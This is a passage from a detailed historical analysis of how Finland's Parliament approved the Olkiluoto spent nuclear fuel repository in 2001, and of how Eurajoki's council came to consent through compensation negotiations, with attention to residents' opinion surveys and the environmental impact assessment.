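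The Environment Committee was less satisfied with the information on costs, which it called inadequate. It asked the Economic Affairs Committee to look into the loans from the State Nuclear Waste Management Fund and to find out roughly what the state might have to pay for monitoring after closure. The Economic Affairs Committee explained the fund in some detail. The fund held about 6.6 billion Finnish marks at the end of 2000, and each nuclear company could borrow back up to 75% of its share against security. The committee gave no figure for monitoring, saying only that it could probably be arranged simply and at reasonable cost.

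On 3 May the Economic Affairs Committee unanimously recommended that the decision stay in force. Seventeen members from seven parties took part, among them a Green and a member of the Left Alliance. The committee heard witnesses from ministries, research institutes, the nuclear companies and Eurajoki. One was a social scientist, and none represented an environmental organisation. The committee preferred disposal to long-term storage for safety reasons, and argued that Finland might be able to export its knowledge and methods if it continued without a break. It also adopted the request for a report to Parliament.

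### The debates and the vote

According to Raittila and Suominen, most speakers in the February debate supported the decision, but about a third were critical in some way. Many of these accepted disposal in bedrock but wanted it done differently. Vahasalo, of the conservative National Coalition Party, asked for a depth of at least 600 metres, and the Green member Pulliainen wanted 700. Syvärinen of the Left Alliance asked how Parliament could be certain of the overall interest of society when safety and environmental effects were still largely unexamined.

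Supporters mostly argued that disposal was safer than continued storage. They also praised the long preparation and trusted the experts, including the industry's own. The Social Democrat Elo told Parliament, almost word for word from Posiva's application, that even the most pessimistic assessments had found negligible effects on health and the environment. A Centre Party member, Myllyniemi, suggested that people ten thousand years from now might insist on tasting uranium.

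By May, both committees had recommended approval, and few members still wanted to voice doubts. Leena Luhtanen, the chair of the Economic Affairs Committee, opened the plenary debate on 16 May and cited twenty years of preparation. She also said that Eurajoki had supported the project unanimously, according to the unrevised record in Finnish Parliament's *Ydinjätepäätös 2001* (2001). The council had actually voted 20 to 7.

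Annika Lapintie of the Left Alliance moved to reject the decision, and Hiltunen, a Christian Democrat, seconded her. Both wanted to keep the fuel in interim storage because nobody had yet offered a safe and risk-free alternative, though interim storage couldn't meet that standard either. Outside the building, Greenpeace put up 500 crosses, each representing ten of the generations that would inherit the waste. Its main technical argument was that Posiva should dig its research tunnels away from the future repository, because research on the site itself would make it harder to assess safety impartially. Television and the next day's newspapers covered the crosses but not this argument.

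Parliament approved the decision by 159 votes to 3 on 18 May, after two days of debate. Nuclear Engineering International reports that one member abstained and 37 were absent. These figures add up to Parliament's 200 seats, so the 149 votes in NS Energy's report are a misprint. Parliament's formal letter to the government, *Riksdagens skrivelse 8/2001 rd* (2001), leaves the decision in force unchanged. It also includes the statement the committees had wanted, which says that the government must report to Parliament on new research and technical progress on the safety of disposal before granting a construction licence.

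Judging by the speeches, members agreed less than the margin implies. Many who had criticised the project in February said in May that they were only letting the research continue. Some newspapers described the vote in the same way, and *Helsingin Sanomat* reported in a headline that Parliament had approved the study of a nuclear waste cave. Raittila and Suominen argue that this made it easier for critics to justify a yes vote to their constituents, and made the few opponents look odd for objecting even to research.

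The description was partly right, because Posiva could start only research immediately. But Parliament had also endorsed the ruling that building the repository was in the overall interest of society, and the Nuclear Energy Act gave it no further vote on those 4,000 tU of spent fuel.

Members knew this, and in February Syvärinen had announced a bill that would give Parliament a vote on the construction licence. Nearly a third of the speakers supported the idea, while Luhtanen defended the existing procedure. In the end, Parliament secured the right to a report, which the government delivered on 11 November 2015 as a prime minister's announcement (Finnish Parliament, *Pääministerin ilmoitus ydinjätehuollon tutkimuksen ja turvallisuuden arvioinnista*, 2015). Olli Rehn, the minister who presented it, warned that it might get technical and joked that Parliament had asked for it in 2001 (Finnish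 Parliament, 2015). The report gave members a chance to question the government, but the government still decided on the licence.

### The fifth reactor and later requests for room

Lapintie's main charge was that the decision was a Trojan horse for more nuclear power in Finland. She pointed out that the application for the repository came before the application for a new reactor, which would produce more waste. The government denied any link. The Environment Committee stressed that the decision covered only existing plants and was not a position for or against new ones. Most members who spoke on the matter, including many opponents of nuclear power, wanted to keep the two questions separate.

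Members of Parliament did not manage to keep the repository decision separate from the question of nuclear energy. Almost half of the speakers in the two debates took some position on nuclear energy. Myllyniemi was pleased that the discussion advanced the idea of building more nuclear power, while the Green member Sinnemäki said that nobody could be naive enough to think waste and power plants were unrelated. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, described the vote as certain to help clear the way for a fifth reactor.

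The documents partly support Lapintie. Posiva had asked for room for new reactors from the start, and the government put off deciding on the 2,500 tU so that it could decide on TVO's reactor and its waste together. It decided on both on 17 January 2002, according to the Finnish Parliament's *Talousvaliokunnan mietintö 9/2002 vp* (2002). *Finnish government approves fifth reactor parliament votes still unclear*, by the anti-nuclear network WISE International, reports that the foreign minister, Erkki Tuomioja, voted for the reactor only because he wanted Parliament to decide on it.

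After backing the reactor, the Finnish Parliament's Economic Affairs Committee also backed the larger repository "for consistency". In an opinion published by the Finnish Parliament (2002), the Environment Committee opposed both and noted that Finland had not yet finally solved the disposal of spent fuel. It could argue this partly because so many supporters had described the 2001 vote as a permit for research.

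Parliament approved the reactor and the additional 2,500 tU on 24 May 2002. The European energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, welcomed the vote the same day and held up Finland as an example in waste management, according to Agence Europe's *Palacio approves Finnish vote for new nuclear power plant* (2002). The Greens left the government in protest, as Kudrik (2002) reported for the environmental group Bellona.

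The Greens' departure counts against the strongest version of Lapintie's charge. Their member on the Economic Affairs Committee had backed the repository a year earlier, and that didn't commit the party to a reactor. The existing plants had also produced waste that needed disposal whether or not Finland built another reactor. There is also no good evidence that the repository vote won people over to nuclear power. Raittila and Suominen saw no sign of it in the speeches, and one Social Democrat, Viitanen, said the discussion had made her wonder whether Finland should produce more waste. But TVO could now apply for a reactor with an approved method and site for disposing of its spent fuel, and opponents found it harder to argue that the country had no plan for the waste. The repository decision probably made the reactor easier to approve without making it inevitable.

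Opposition was greater in 2010, when Parliament voted 159 to 35 to extend the repository for the spent fuel of a fourth reactor at Olkiluoto, according to Finland Abroad's *Parliament approves construction of two new nuclear power plant units*. The 2001 vote had been 159 to 3.

Fennovoima, which received its own decision in principle in 2010, was a harder case because it owned no part of Posiva. That year, Parliament asked the government to help start talks between Fennovoima, Posiva and Posiva's owners about where Fennovoima's fuel would go. A decision in principle could allow Posiva to take more fuel, but it didn't guarantee that Posiva's owners would share the space with a competitor.

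The operating licence of October 2026 is for 6,500 tU, the total that Posiva had requested in its letter of November 2000.

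## How was the consent of Eurajoki's council won?

The government and Parliament could approve the repository only because Eurajoki's council had voted for it on 24 January 2000. Until December 1994, the municipality's policy ruled out any disposal of high-level nuclear waste on its territory. The council moved from refusal to consent in several steps, and in the two years before the vote its leading members bargained with TVO and Posiva over what the municipality would receive.

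The best evidence on the bargaining is the minutes of the Vuojoki working party, a joint group of the municipality, TVO and Posiva that met 21 times between January 1998 and January 2000. Researchers could read them only after a ruling by the Supreme Administrative Court in 2006. Matti Kojo used them to reconstruct the talks in *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (2008). The minutes are terse and leave out informal contacts and the discussions of TVO's board. They are better evidence of what each side asked for, and when, than of why councillors voted as they did.

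### From a ban to a cooperation agreement

Eurajoki's council approved TVO's nuclear plant in 1973 on the condition that the waste would go elsewhere, according to *The Future of Consent Based Siting* (Kojo 2013). Vesa Jalonen, then president of the council, recalled in *How to Cope with Nuclear Power Plants and Final Disposal?* (2014) that TVO had originally announced that the waste would never come to Eurajoki. *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen 2021) uses municipal documents to show that Eurajoki asked TVO in 1980 to promise that no high-level waste would go into one part of Olkiluoto. In its 1982 strategic plan, the municipality opposed a repository anywhere in Eurajoki.

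The government's 1983 schedule then made TVO look for a Finnish site, while spent fuel from Loviisa still went to the Soviet Union. Altti Lucander, the council's vice-chair, says many residents concluded that TVO was breaking its word. His account is in *핀란드 Olkiluoto 원전의 사용후연료 최종처분장의 선택과 수용에 있어서 대중의 참여* (2007), the Korean version of a talk on how Eurajoki came to accept the repository. When TVO chose Olkiluoto for fieldwork in 1987, the municipal board noted the choice but took no position. TVO legally needed only the landowner's permission. But in 1986, soon after the Chernobyl accident, it had tried to start work in the municipality of Ikaalinen, and local resistance had stopped it almost at once. According to Kari and colleagues, TVO learned from this that it also needed local political support.

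Eurajoki's municipal report, a long-term planning document, contained a sentence that committed Eurajoki to keeping high-level waste out. In 1993 the council split 13 to 13, with one abstention, on whether to delete it. Lucander recounts that the chair opposed the deletion, so the sentence stayed. In December 1994 the council voted 15 to 10 to delete it, with two abstentions.

The main event between the two votes was the national ban on exporting and importing nuclear waste. The export ban meant that TVO's spent fuel, already in pools at Olkiluoto, would stay in Finland. Eurajoki could still refuse to have the fuel buried at Olkiluoto, but it could no longer expect the fuel to go abroad. The import ban addressed the worry that a repository in Eurajoki would attract waste from other countries.

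Supporters could also present the deletion as a modest step, since it did not commit Eurajoki to anything. Lucander describes the aim as starting the discussion without a prior position, so that the council wouldn't answer the question before anybody had asked it.

Councillors were already thinking about money, though. They had realised that the repository might go to the neighbouring municipality, a few hundred metres from the Olkiluoto site, and that the neighbour would then collect the property tax. The local group of the National Coalition Party pressed hardest for a change. In 1993 it had proposed a joint body with TVO to calculate how a repository would affect the municipality's finances, and had described disposal as a high-tech industry with no negative effects.

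In August 1995, eight months after the ban ended, the municipality and TVO signed a cooperation agreement. TVO wanted to develop nuclear waste management at Olkiluoto, and the municipality mainly wanted to protect its tax revenue. TVO promised to take the municipality's interests into account, and the agreement included the idea of compensation for costs that TVO's activities demonstrably caused. In return, the municipality promised to decide matters concerning TVO objectively, with sufficient expertise and without delay. TVO had thus accepted paying compensation as part of the relationship almost four years before Posiva applied for a decision in principle.

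### Tax revenue and the rivalry with Loviisa

TVO was the largest employer in Eurajoki. Between 1984 and 1990 it paid the municipality €18.5 million in tax, about a third of local tax revenue. A national reform then abolished the tax on presumed business income that had produced much of this money, and replaced it with a property tax based on the value of the facilities. Kojo writes that the reform shocked the municipality's economy. State subsidies were falling at the same time.

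The repository offered a new source of property tax, which Posiva expected to peak at about €1.8 million in 2021. Eurajoki has remained dependent on the industry. In 2010 TVO and Posiva supplied almost a third of its total tax revenue, according to Kari and colleagues.

Eurajoki had bargaining power because Posiva could not get a decision in principle for Olkiluoto without the council's consent. Posiva was also working to the government's long-standing deadline of choosing a site by the end of 2000. But the municipality could not easily threaten the company that supported it. Olkiluoto already had a nuclear plant and a store of spent fuel, and local opinion was fairly favourable.

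Eurajoki's main rival was Loviisa, which Posiva had added as a candidate in 1997. Like Eurajoki, Loviisa had a nuclear plant and a favourable majority, and it would have collected the same kind of property tax. The two inland candidates were weaker rivals. In Äänekoski, a protest movement had helped to elect a more sceptical council, one of its members told a 2001 workshop summarised by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

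Supporters of the repository in Eurajoki used the rivalry between the candidate municipalities in local debate. They warned that if Eurajoki hesitated, the spent fuel might stay in its pools or go to another municipality, and Eurajoki would lose the tax either way. They also warned that the government might take over the choice of site, which would leave the candidates with nothing to negotiate. The government showed no sign of doing so, and Kojo therefore treats these warnings mainly as a way to win over other councillors.

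Loviisa was probably a weaker competitor than the warnings implied. It had less room for a repository, less of the spent fuel, and an active protest movement, whose representative later claimed credit for keeping the repository out. But Eurajoki's negotiators did not know how Posiva would choose. Kojo takes their moderate demands as a sign that they were unsure of their position.

### The bargain over the Vuojoki mansion

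Eurajoki owned Vuojoki, an Empire-style mansion that had served as the municipal old people's home since 1936. In April 1997 the municipality had no plans to replace the home. By August its representatives were meeting with TVO to discuss a new building, and the minutes list the subject under nuclear waste management. Kojo infers that the idea of using the mansion as a bargaining chip arose between April and August.

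The Vuojoki working party first met on 22 January 1998. Its nine members were the municipal manager, four local politicians, two representatives of Posiva and two of TVO. The companies at first replied that a new home for the elderly was the municipality's business. They did not think the mansion would make useful offices, but they were willing to look for a use that would improve the image of everyone involved. The group agreed to tell the media only in general terms that it was considering ideas for the building.

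That August the municipal members met without the companies and decided to ask for the cost of a new home for the elderly and a moderate payment covering 2000 to 2010, the planning years in which the repository would yield no property tax. They also decided to seek a mandate from the council's Social Democratic, Centre and National Coalition groups. According to Lucander, early money mattered locally because one objection to the repository was that the council had to decide long before the municipality saw any significant economic benefit. Construction was not expected for about 15 years.

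The council was meanwhile preparing a new long-term strategy. It had hired a consultant in 1997 to compare Eurajoki with other municipalities, and in 1998 it worked with local businesses on scenarios of success and failure. In June the Social Democrats asked for an early decision on the repository, arguing that a positive attitude would help pay for better health and social services. In December 1998 the council approved the resulting "Olkiluoto Vision", which favoured both a new reactor and a repository.

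The first negotiations over compensation followed on 15 January 1999, so the council had declared its support before it knew how much Eurajoki would receive. Declaring support this early must have weakened any threat to use the veto. It made more sense as a signal to Posiva that Eurajoki was a safer choice than Loviisa.

In a second round of talks in February, the municipality kept its demands unchanged. It had planned to put the mansion into a property company and sell shares, but TVO and Posiva proposed a lease instead. The municipality agreed on condition that it received the rent and the loan in advance and that the companies made a long-term commitment. By the end of the month, the two sides had drafted the Vuojoki agreement. Posiva would lease the mansion and lend the municipality the money for a new home for the elderly, and the municipality would repay the loan out of the rent. The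 lease was for 40 years, according to Lucander.

### A tax dispute and a deleted argument about safety

Early in 1999 TVO appealed against the 1993 property tax on its nuclear plant. If it won, Eurajoki would have to pay back about €1 million. TVO's managing director argued that shareholders might have held the board and management to account if they had not appealed. That may well be true, but the appeal also made Eurajoki, which depended on TVO's money, need it more during negotiations over the repository.

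On 26 February the working party decided to deal with the property tax as well. The wider liaison group, which was supposed to set its tasks, made a similar decision a few days later. TVO's managing director now attended, and the municipality brought in its accountant and later the chair of the council. In March TVO offered to make up for the lost tax with a loan for a planned ice hockey stadium and a larger Vuojoki loan. A smaller group considered other ideas, including support for housing and a science programme at the local upper secondary school.

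The municipality also wanted the state to set a higher property tax rate for the repository than for a power plant, and to ignore this revenue in the national system that evens out municipal income. It planned to have both requests settled before the council gave its statement on the repository. TVO and Posiva objected strongly. They feared a delay to the application and unpredictable political effects, and they said the requests put the Vuojoki agreement at risk. They tried to persuade the municipality to include the requests in its later statement instead, but it refused and sent them to the ministry at the end of March 1999. Six months later, the government proposed that the higher rate for nuclear facilities should apply to a repository too, as Kari and colleagues report.

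A draft had justified the higher tax rate partly by the increased safety risks of disposal. The companies commented on this argument in the working party and got the municipality to remove it from the final document. Kojo considers this an important success for the industry, because a warning about safety from the host municipality would have affected the public debate.

Eurajoki had been ready to tell the state that a repository would increase the risk to its residents, and it deleted the point at the request of the companies that wanted to build one. The minutes record this, but the residents, the other councillors and the members of Parliament who later praised Eurajoki's support could not read them. The deletion is not evidence that anybody concealed a known hazard, because the municipality had no safety study of its own and had raised the risk in order to ask for more tax.

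### The first vote and the condition of a single site

The working party settled the Vuojoki agreement in April. Posiva's managing director noted that it contained every economic benefit the municipality had requested from Posiva for the repository. The municipality had also wanted a separate payment for the research and construction years, and the two sides now treated the rent and the loan as covering that payment.

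The municipal board recommended the agreement on the condition that Posiva consider Eurajoki as the only site for the repository. The minutes of the working party contain no discussion of this condition. The council approved the agreement on 3 May 1999 by 20 votes to 7. Posiva and the municipality signed it on 26 May. On the same day, Posiva applied for a decision in principle and named Olkiluoto as the only site. According to the Finnish Government, Posiva's reasons for the choice included the favourable "climate of attitudes" in Eurajoki.

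Posiva could have applied for Olkiluoto and Loviisa together. It gave up that freedom by naming only Olkiluoto, but this kept the government and Parliament from choosing the site and secured the commitment of Eurajoki, the host Posiva preferred.

The condition left Eurajoki without competitors. Posiva no longer had a second site in its application, so a refusal by Eurajoki's council would have forced the company to start again elsewhere. The council had approved only a contract in its May vote and was still legally free to refuse the repository. Eurajoki's bargaining position was therefore stronger after the application than before, and the municipality used it in January 2000.

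### The second tax settlement

By December 1999 Eurajoki had lost its case over the 1993 tax in the Supreme Administrative Court. At the end of that month, TVO appealed against the 1994 tax as well. Eurajoki now expected to repay another €1.19 million in March 2001, which would leave it short of cash. It told TVO that it wanted the same amount in compensation and that the parties must agree on this before the council voted on the repository on 24 January. TVO could choose the form of the compensation.

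TVO's representative already had the board's permission to make an offer. The company would buy the municipality's share of a water area around Olkiluoto and Orjasaari for €0.84 million and pay €50,000 a year for five years into the Eurajoki Business Development Fund, a total of €1.09 million. TVO also promised to pay for local schools to use the ice stadium, though the minutes don't include the cost, and to lend the municipality €2.35 million on cheap terms.

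TVO did not want a single agreement covering all this, and it wanted the property tax left out of every contract, because a company may not compensate a municipality for taxes that the law requires. On paper, TVO therefore agreed only to buy some water and support local business. The minutes show that both sides had worked out the package to replace the lost tax, and that the municipality had tied the package's timing to the vote on the repository.

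### Loans, purchases and gifts

The sums in the minutes add up to about €10.8 million, but about €9.7 million of that was loans, so the total is a poor measure of how much Eurajoki gained.

| Purpose | Company | Million euros | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| New old people's home | Posiva | 6.39 | Loan, repaid from the rent on the mansion |
| Part of the 1993 tax settlement | Posiva | 0.5 | Loan, also repaid from the rent |
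| Ice stadium company, the rest of the 1993 tax settlement | TVO | 0.5 | Loan |
| Help with the municipality's shortage of cash | TVO | 2.35 | Loan at three quarters of the euribor rate |
| Water area, part of the 1994 tax settlement | TVO | 0.84 | Purchase |
| Business Development Fund, part of the 1994 tax settlement | TVO | 0.25 | Gift |
| Ice time for schools | TVO | Not recorded | Gift |

The €250,000 for the business fund was the only outright gift of money with a recorded amount. The cheap loan of €2.35 million was worth only the interest it saved. If the euribor, the rate at which European banks lend to each other, were 4%, the municipality would pay 3% and save about €23,500 a year compared with borrowing at the euribor. How much the water purchase was worth to the municipality depends on whether anyone else would have paid the €0.84 million.

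The Vuojoki loans are harder to classify. The municipality had to repay €6.89 million, but it used the rent Posiva paid for the mansion, so it got a new old people's home without drawing on its other income. In effect, Posiva paid about €170,000 a year for the use of the mansion, spread over 40 years and before interest. Part of this was ordinary rent and part was a payment for goodwill. The goodwill share was probably large, since the companies had seen little use for the mansion as offices. By 2007 Posiva used one part of the house, and a foundation it had helped set up ran the rest.

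The tax settlements made up for money that Eurajoki had to return to TVO, so they brought it little or no net gain. Counting them as a reward for accepting the repository would exaggerate what the municipality received.

Kojo calls the municipality's demands moderate, and a comparison with the expected tax supports this. At its estimated peak of €1.8 million a year, the repository's property tax would add up to more than the whole Vuojoki loan in about four years. The agreement gave Eurajoki an immediate benefit, but the tax was worth far more over the life of the repository.

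### The vote of 24 January 2000 and the appeal

The Vuojoki working party also prepared the favourable statement on which the council voted. The law made Posiva's application depend on an independent decision by the municipality, but Posiva and its main shareholder sat in the group that prepared that decision. Although the council could have rejected or rewritten the statement, the companies had a part in wording it and the opponents did not.

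The council knew the conclusions of the preliminary safety appraisal that STUK had delivered earlier in January. Newspapers and television covered the meeting, and viewers could watch an hour of the debate, according to Lucander. Supporters spoke of jobs and income, and of a moral duty to deal with the waste from electricity that had benefited Eurajoki. They thought the project would be good for the municipality's image and that STUK would supervise it properly. Opponents feared environmental damage, a bad reputation and the arrival of foreign waste. They also thought Eurajoki was becoming too dependent on the nuclear industry.

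The council approved the statement by 20 votes to 7, the same as in May. It accepted the repository on condition that the site would hold only spent fuel produced in Finland. National law already required this, but the condition put the municipality's own refusal of foreign waste on record in case Parliament ever changed the law.

The application before the council was still the original one, for up to 9,000 tU. Eurajoki therefore consented to a repository more than twice as large as the one the government approved in December.

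Opponents appealed to the administrative court and then to the Supreme Administrative Court, but lost both times. The council's statement became legally valid on 17 November 2000, almost ten months after the vote. The appeals did not change the terms, but Palonen writes that they delayed the government's decision until December.

### Why did the council agree?

Posiva's staff have mostly attributed the outcome to trust. Juhani Vira, its vice president for research, titled his article on the choice of Eurajoki *Winning Citizen Trust*. At the 2001 workshop, Veijo Ryhänen of Posiva said that the good record of the existing waste facilities at Olkiluoto and Loviisa had helped create confidence. He also stressed the value of clear laws and a stepwise decision process. Palonen links public support to the competence and openness of the organisations involved, and reports that acceptance was highest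 in places that already had nuclear power.

Kojo lists *Winning Citizen Trust* (Vira 2006) among several papers that praise the smooth choice of site without mentioning the compensation negotiations. Some of these omissions may come from ignorance, since the minutes were closed, and some may have been deliberate. Ignorance is not a good excuse for Posiva, whose managing director took part in the talks. Eurajoki's politicians have been more open about the money. Jalonen, for example, lists the immediate economic benefit of the mansion among the advantages of cooperation.

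By 2000 TVO had run reactors at Olkiluoto for more than twenty years, and both Lucander and Jalonen say that this experience reassured people. That trust and familiarity help to explain why a repository was easier to accept in Eurajoki than in Äänekoski. They explain the timing less well, because TVO had already run the plant for years when the council voted in 1993 to keep its ban.

Economic dependence alone does not explain the council's consent either. TVO paid a third of the municipality's taxes in the 1980s, yet Eurajoki opposed a repository throughout that decade. In the early 1990s, this income became less secure, and a repository became a way to replace it. The export ban had also made it likely that some Finnish municipality would get both the waste and the tax revenue.

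In *Community Divided*, Kari, Kojo and Litmanen (2010) call these two explanations the "nuclear oasis", where a place accepts nuclear projects because it depends on them economically, and "industry awareness", where people accept them because they know the industry. The two are difficult to separate in Eurajoki because the same company provided both the jobs and the experience. The working party spent most of its time on money, which seems to favour dependence, but negotiators who already believed that the repository would be safe would have done the same.

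Their belief rested largely on STUK, the regulator. The municipality left it to STUK to review Posiva's safety assessment and did not consult independent experts. Kari and colleagues call this a "bystander partnership", in which the host looks after its finances and trusts the authorities with safety. Loviisa had asked for public money so that municipalities could review Posiva's plans themselves, but the state granted none. Lucander told the 2001 workshop that a municipality has to rely on the regulator as its specialist adviser.

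It was reasonable for a council of 27 part-time politicians to leave the assessment of safety to STUK, and Kojo argues that trust in safety made it possible to negotiate over compensation at all. But relying on STUK also meant that the council's vote added little to what anyone knew about safety. The councillors were mostly trusting STUK to find any problem later, when they would no longer have a veto.

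Kojo gives more weight than most accounts to a few leaders of the party groups, who he writes held the council's veto power in practice. They opened the negotiations over compensation and kept in close touch with TVO. The working party repeatedly widened its own task before the liaison group had approved the change, which fits his description. Jalonen, however, says that councillors voted according to their own opinions and not by party, and points out that Eurajoki has never had a Green Party. The leaders clearly shaped the proposal and its timing, but the minutes can't show how many of the 20 votes they secured.

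Fifteen councillors voted to lift the ban in 1994, more than two years before the mansion became part of the bargaining, so the agreement can't explain that change. The export ban and the hope of tax revenue explain it better. Support had risen to 20 by May 1999, but councils serve four-year terms, so at least one election had changed the membership by then. Some of the fifteen may also have wanted only an open discussion in 1994 and decided in favour of the repository later, when there was an agreement to vote on.

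The compensation probably had its greatest effect on how quickly and firmly the council consented. It gave supporters an early benefit to point to when the project's tax revenue was two decades away, and it settled a property tax dispute that could have damaged relations with TVO just before the vote. Eurajoki might well have agreed without the compensation, but its negotiators did not risk losing TVO's money and insisted on a settlement before 24 January.

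## What did residents think, and how much say did they have?

Eurajoki's council consented to the repository without a referendum. Finnish municipalities can hold non-binding referendums, but local politicians preferred to let elected representatives decide as usual. In a 1997 University of Tampere survey of policymakers, 79% of those in Eurajoki agreed that the council should have the final word, as Kari and colleagues report in *Community Divided*. The main evidence of what residents themselves wanted comes from opinion surveys, several of which the nuclear companies paid for.

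### Opinion in the candidate municipalities in the 1990s

| Date | Who carried out the survey | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Every year from 1983 | The power companies (*Energy Attitudes of the Finns*) | National sample, plus a local sample of about 230 people; Eurajoki included from 1984 |
| November 1994 | Osmo Kurki, University of Jyväskylä | Questionnaires to 300 people in Eurajoki and 600 in Kuhmo and Äänekoski; 49% replied in Eurajoki and Kuhmo, 58% in Äänekoski |
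| December 1996 | VTT, the state technical research centre, and the University of Jyväskylä, with public research money | Questionnaires to 600 people in Eurajoki, 1,200 each in Kuhmo and Äänekoski, and 600 elsewhere; 51% replied |
| Early 1999 | Suomen Gallup, paid by Posiva | Telephone poll of a tenth of the population in each of the four candidate municipalities |

The 1996 survey was mainly about which environmental effects of disposal mattered to people. The 1999 poll measured general acceptance and was the only one of the four to compare all the candidate municipalities just before Posiva chose between them. *EIA and Decision Making in Search of Each other* (Hokkanen, 2001) reports that the poll found majorities in favour in Eurajoki and Loviisa but not in Kuhmo or Äänekoski. TVO puts the share in favour in Eurajoki that year at 59%, presumably from the same poll.

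From 1992 to 2000, the companies' annual survey included a statement about accepting disposal in one's own municipality if research showed it to be safe. In 1992, 41% of Eurajoki's respondents agreed and 49% disagreed. A year later, 49% agreed and 39% disagreed, although the council still had its ban on high-level waste. With a sample of 230, each figure could be off by six or seven percentage points, so some of that change may be chance. Agreement kept rising and reached 62% in 1999. The rise began before the export ban and several years before anyone negotiated over the Vuojoki mansion, so neither can have started it.

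The annual survey's results for 1999, the last before the council's vote, depend heavily on the question:

| Statement, 1999 | Eurajoki: agree | Eurajoki: disagree | Finland: agree | Finland: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste can be disposed of safely in the Finnish bedrock | 46% | 38% | 30% | 51% |
| Would accept disposal in own municipality if research showed it to be safe | 62% | 30% | 32% | 54% |
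| Nuclear waste is a constant threat to the life of future generations | 53% | 34% | 71% | 15% |

At least 16% of respondents in Eurajoki would have accepted a repository if research had shown it to be safe, but did not agree that safe disposal was possible. Their consent depended on evidence that Posiva had not yet produced. The council could not wait for that evidence before voting, because its veto ended with the decision in principle, years before the evidence could exist.

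Other wordings produced less support. In 1994, the annual survey found that 51% of Eurajoki's respondents would accept a safe repository and 34% would not. That November, a month before the council lifted its ban, Kurki gave residents a statement that rejected a repository in their home municipality even if disposal in the bedrock would be safe. 38% agreed and 37% disagreed. Both surveys asked people to assume that disposal was safe, but in Kurki's, agreeing with the statement meant rejecting the repository. Kurki had only about 150 replies from Eurajoki, so part of the difference could be chance. Far more residents, 84%, thought that Finland had to take care of its own nuclear waste.

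Together, the surveys suggest that Eurajoki would probably have voted yes in a referendum in 1999 or 2000. Kuhmo and Äänekoski would probably have voted no. The majority in Eurajoki was smaller among residents than on the council, with about 60% of residents in favour compared with 74% of the councillors who voted. A poll is not a full substitute for a referendum, because a campaign would have given opponents a reason to organise and residents a reason to study the proposal.

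*Cultural approach to the perception of risk*, a conference paper from the University of Jyväskylä, reports that opponents in Eurajoki, Kuhmo and Äänekoski tended to have less education, lower incomes, lower-status jobs and less knowledge of the facility. Reluctance to have the facility nearby was common in two of the three municipalities, while opinion in the third had split into two opposing camps. People with little money and status may also have had less to gain from the project and less reason to trust its promoters, so a lack of information may not fully explain their opposition.

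The surveys also had a practical use for the companies. Kurki, who became a communications manager at Posiva in 1996, wrote in 1995 that TVO could keep to its schedule only if more than half of the councillors supported the repository, which in practice meant winning over at least half of the residents. Kari and colleagues describe resident surveys as a tool for monitoring local opinion and checking whether a company's communications are working. They add that Finland concentrated on this monitoring and made no real effort to develop new ways for citizens to take part.

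### The environmental impact assessment

The environmental impact assessment of 1997 to 1999 was residents' main formal opportunity to raise their own questions rather than answer those in a survey. Finland had introduced such assessments in 1994, partly to improve planning and partly to increase public participation. Posiva, as the developer, carried out the assessment. Regional environment centres normally supervised assessments, but the Ministry of Trade and Industry supervised those for nuclear projects.

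Posiva began in the autumn of 1997 with four meetings in each candidate municipality, two open to everyone and two for representatives of local associations. It wanted to learn which effects local people considered most important so that it could include them in the study. It also had an office in each municipality and organised exhibitions, small-group discussions, interviews and meetings with councillors. Finnish Energy, the industry association, says of these years that residents "were heard, and their questions answered".

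In February 1998 Posiva submitted its assessment programme, a plan of what it would study. The ministry displayed it for two months in the candidate municipalities and their 27 neighbours, and anyone could comment in writing. The ministry received 104 comments from individuals and 21 from associations and companies, Hokkanen reports. Sixty-one comments came from Kuhmo and the surrounding area and 8 from Eurajoki, about one for every 750 Eurajoki residents. Almost all the comments were critical. People complained about the lack of alternatives to the plan and about how Posiva intended to study its social effects.

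The ministry found the programme broad enough but asked Posiva to study more widely the alternatives within geological disposal and the radiation effects at every stage of the project. It also asked Posiva to examine the effects on each municipality's image and economy, and the attitudes of its residents. Posiva then did a comprehensive study of social impacts, which is one reason so much is known about residents' fears in the four municipalities. Those fears were strongest in Kuhmo and Äänekoski.

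The assessment did not reopen the choice of method. The Nuclear Energy Act already required permanent disposal in Finland, so residents could influence what Posiva studied about a repository but had little chance of getting an alternative to one. Hokkanen argues that this discouraged participation and made people more critical of the assessment.

Juhani Vira of Posiva credited the process with one important change, the government's requirement that the fuel remain retrievable after closure. He told a 2001 workshop that retrieval had come up as an issue during the assessment and that this led to the requirement, according to the summary in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Stakeholder Involvement and Confidence in the Process of Decision-making for the Disposal* (2002). That is plausible as part of the explanation, but the immediate cause was the environment minister's proposal to the government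 in March 1999, and a Green minister might have made the proposal anyway.

The timing of the final stage weakened participation further. Posiva published its assessment report in May 1999 as part of its application for a decision in principle, and the ministry displayed the report from 21 June to 20 August. By the time people could comment on the comparison of four sites, Posiva had chosen one and signed a contract with the host municipality. Hokkanen writes that running the assessment and the application at the same time confused people and reduced participation. Many people in the other municipalities felt that the contract had broken the rules of the assessment, and official opinion in Loviisa was openly critical.

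### The hearing and the opponents' case

The ministry held the public hearing on Posiva's application on 9 November 1999 and declared the assessment report sufficient the same month. Opponents could still object to Olkiluoto or to disposal in general, but the competition between the sites was over. Anne Väätäinen of the ministry later called its hearings successful as public participation but acknowledged problems because the nuclear energy and environmental assessment laws did not fit together well.

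The organised opposition was strongest outside Eurajoki. In Äänekoski, the Kivetty movement was named after the area Posiva was investigating. Its representative, Kimmo Tuikka, told the 2001 workshop that the town had long suffered from a poor image and had only recently overcome it. The movement doubted the fuel could be transported there safely and pointed out that the area lacked the necessary infrastructure. It concluded that the town would gain nothing overall. Tuikka also asked whether an assessment by Posiva could be independent, and whether Finland might end up with waste from other EU countries.

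Äänekoski's opponents had good reason to weigh the benefits differently from people in Eurajoki. Äänekoski had no nuclear plant or spent fuel, so both the risk and the workforce's expertise would have had to come from outside. Eurajoki would have spent fuel in its pools for at least some decades, whichever site Posiva chose.

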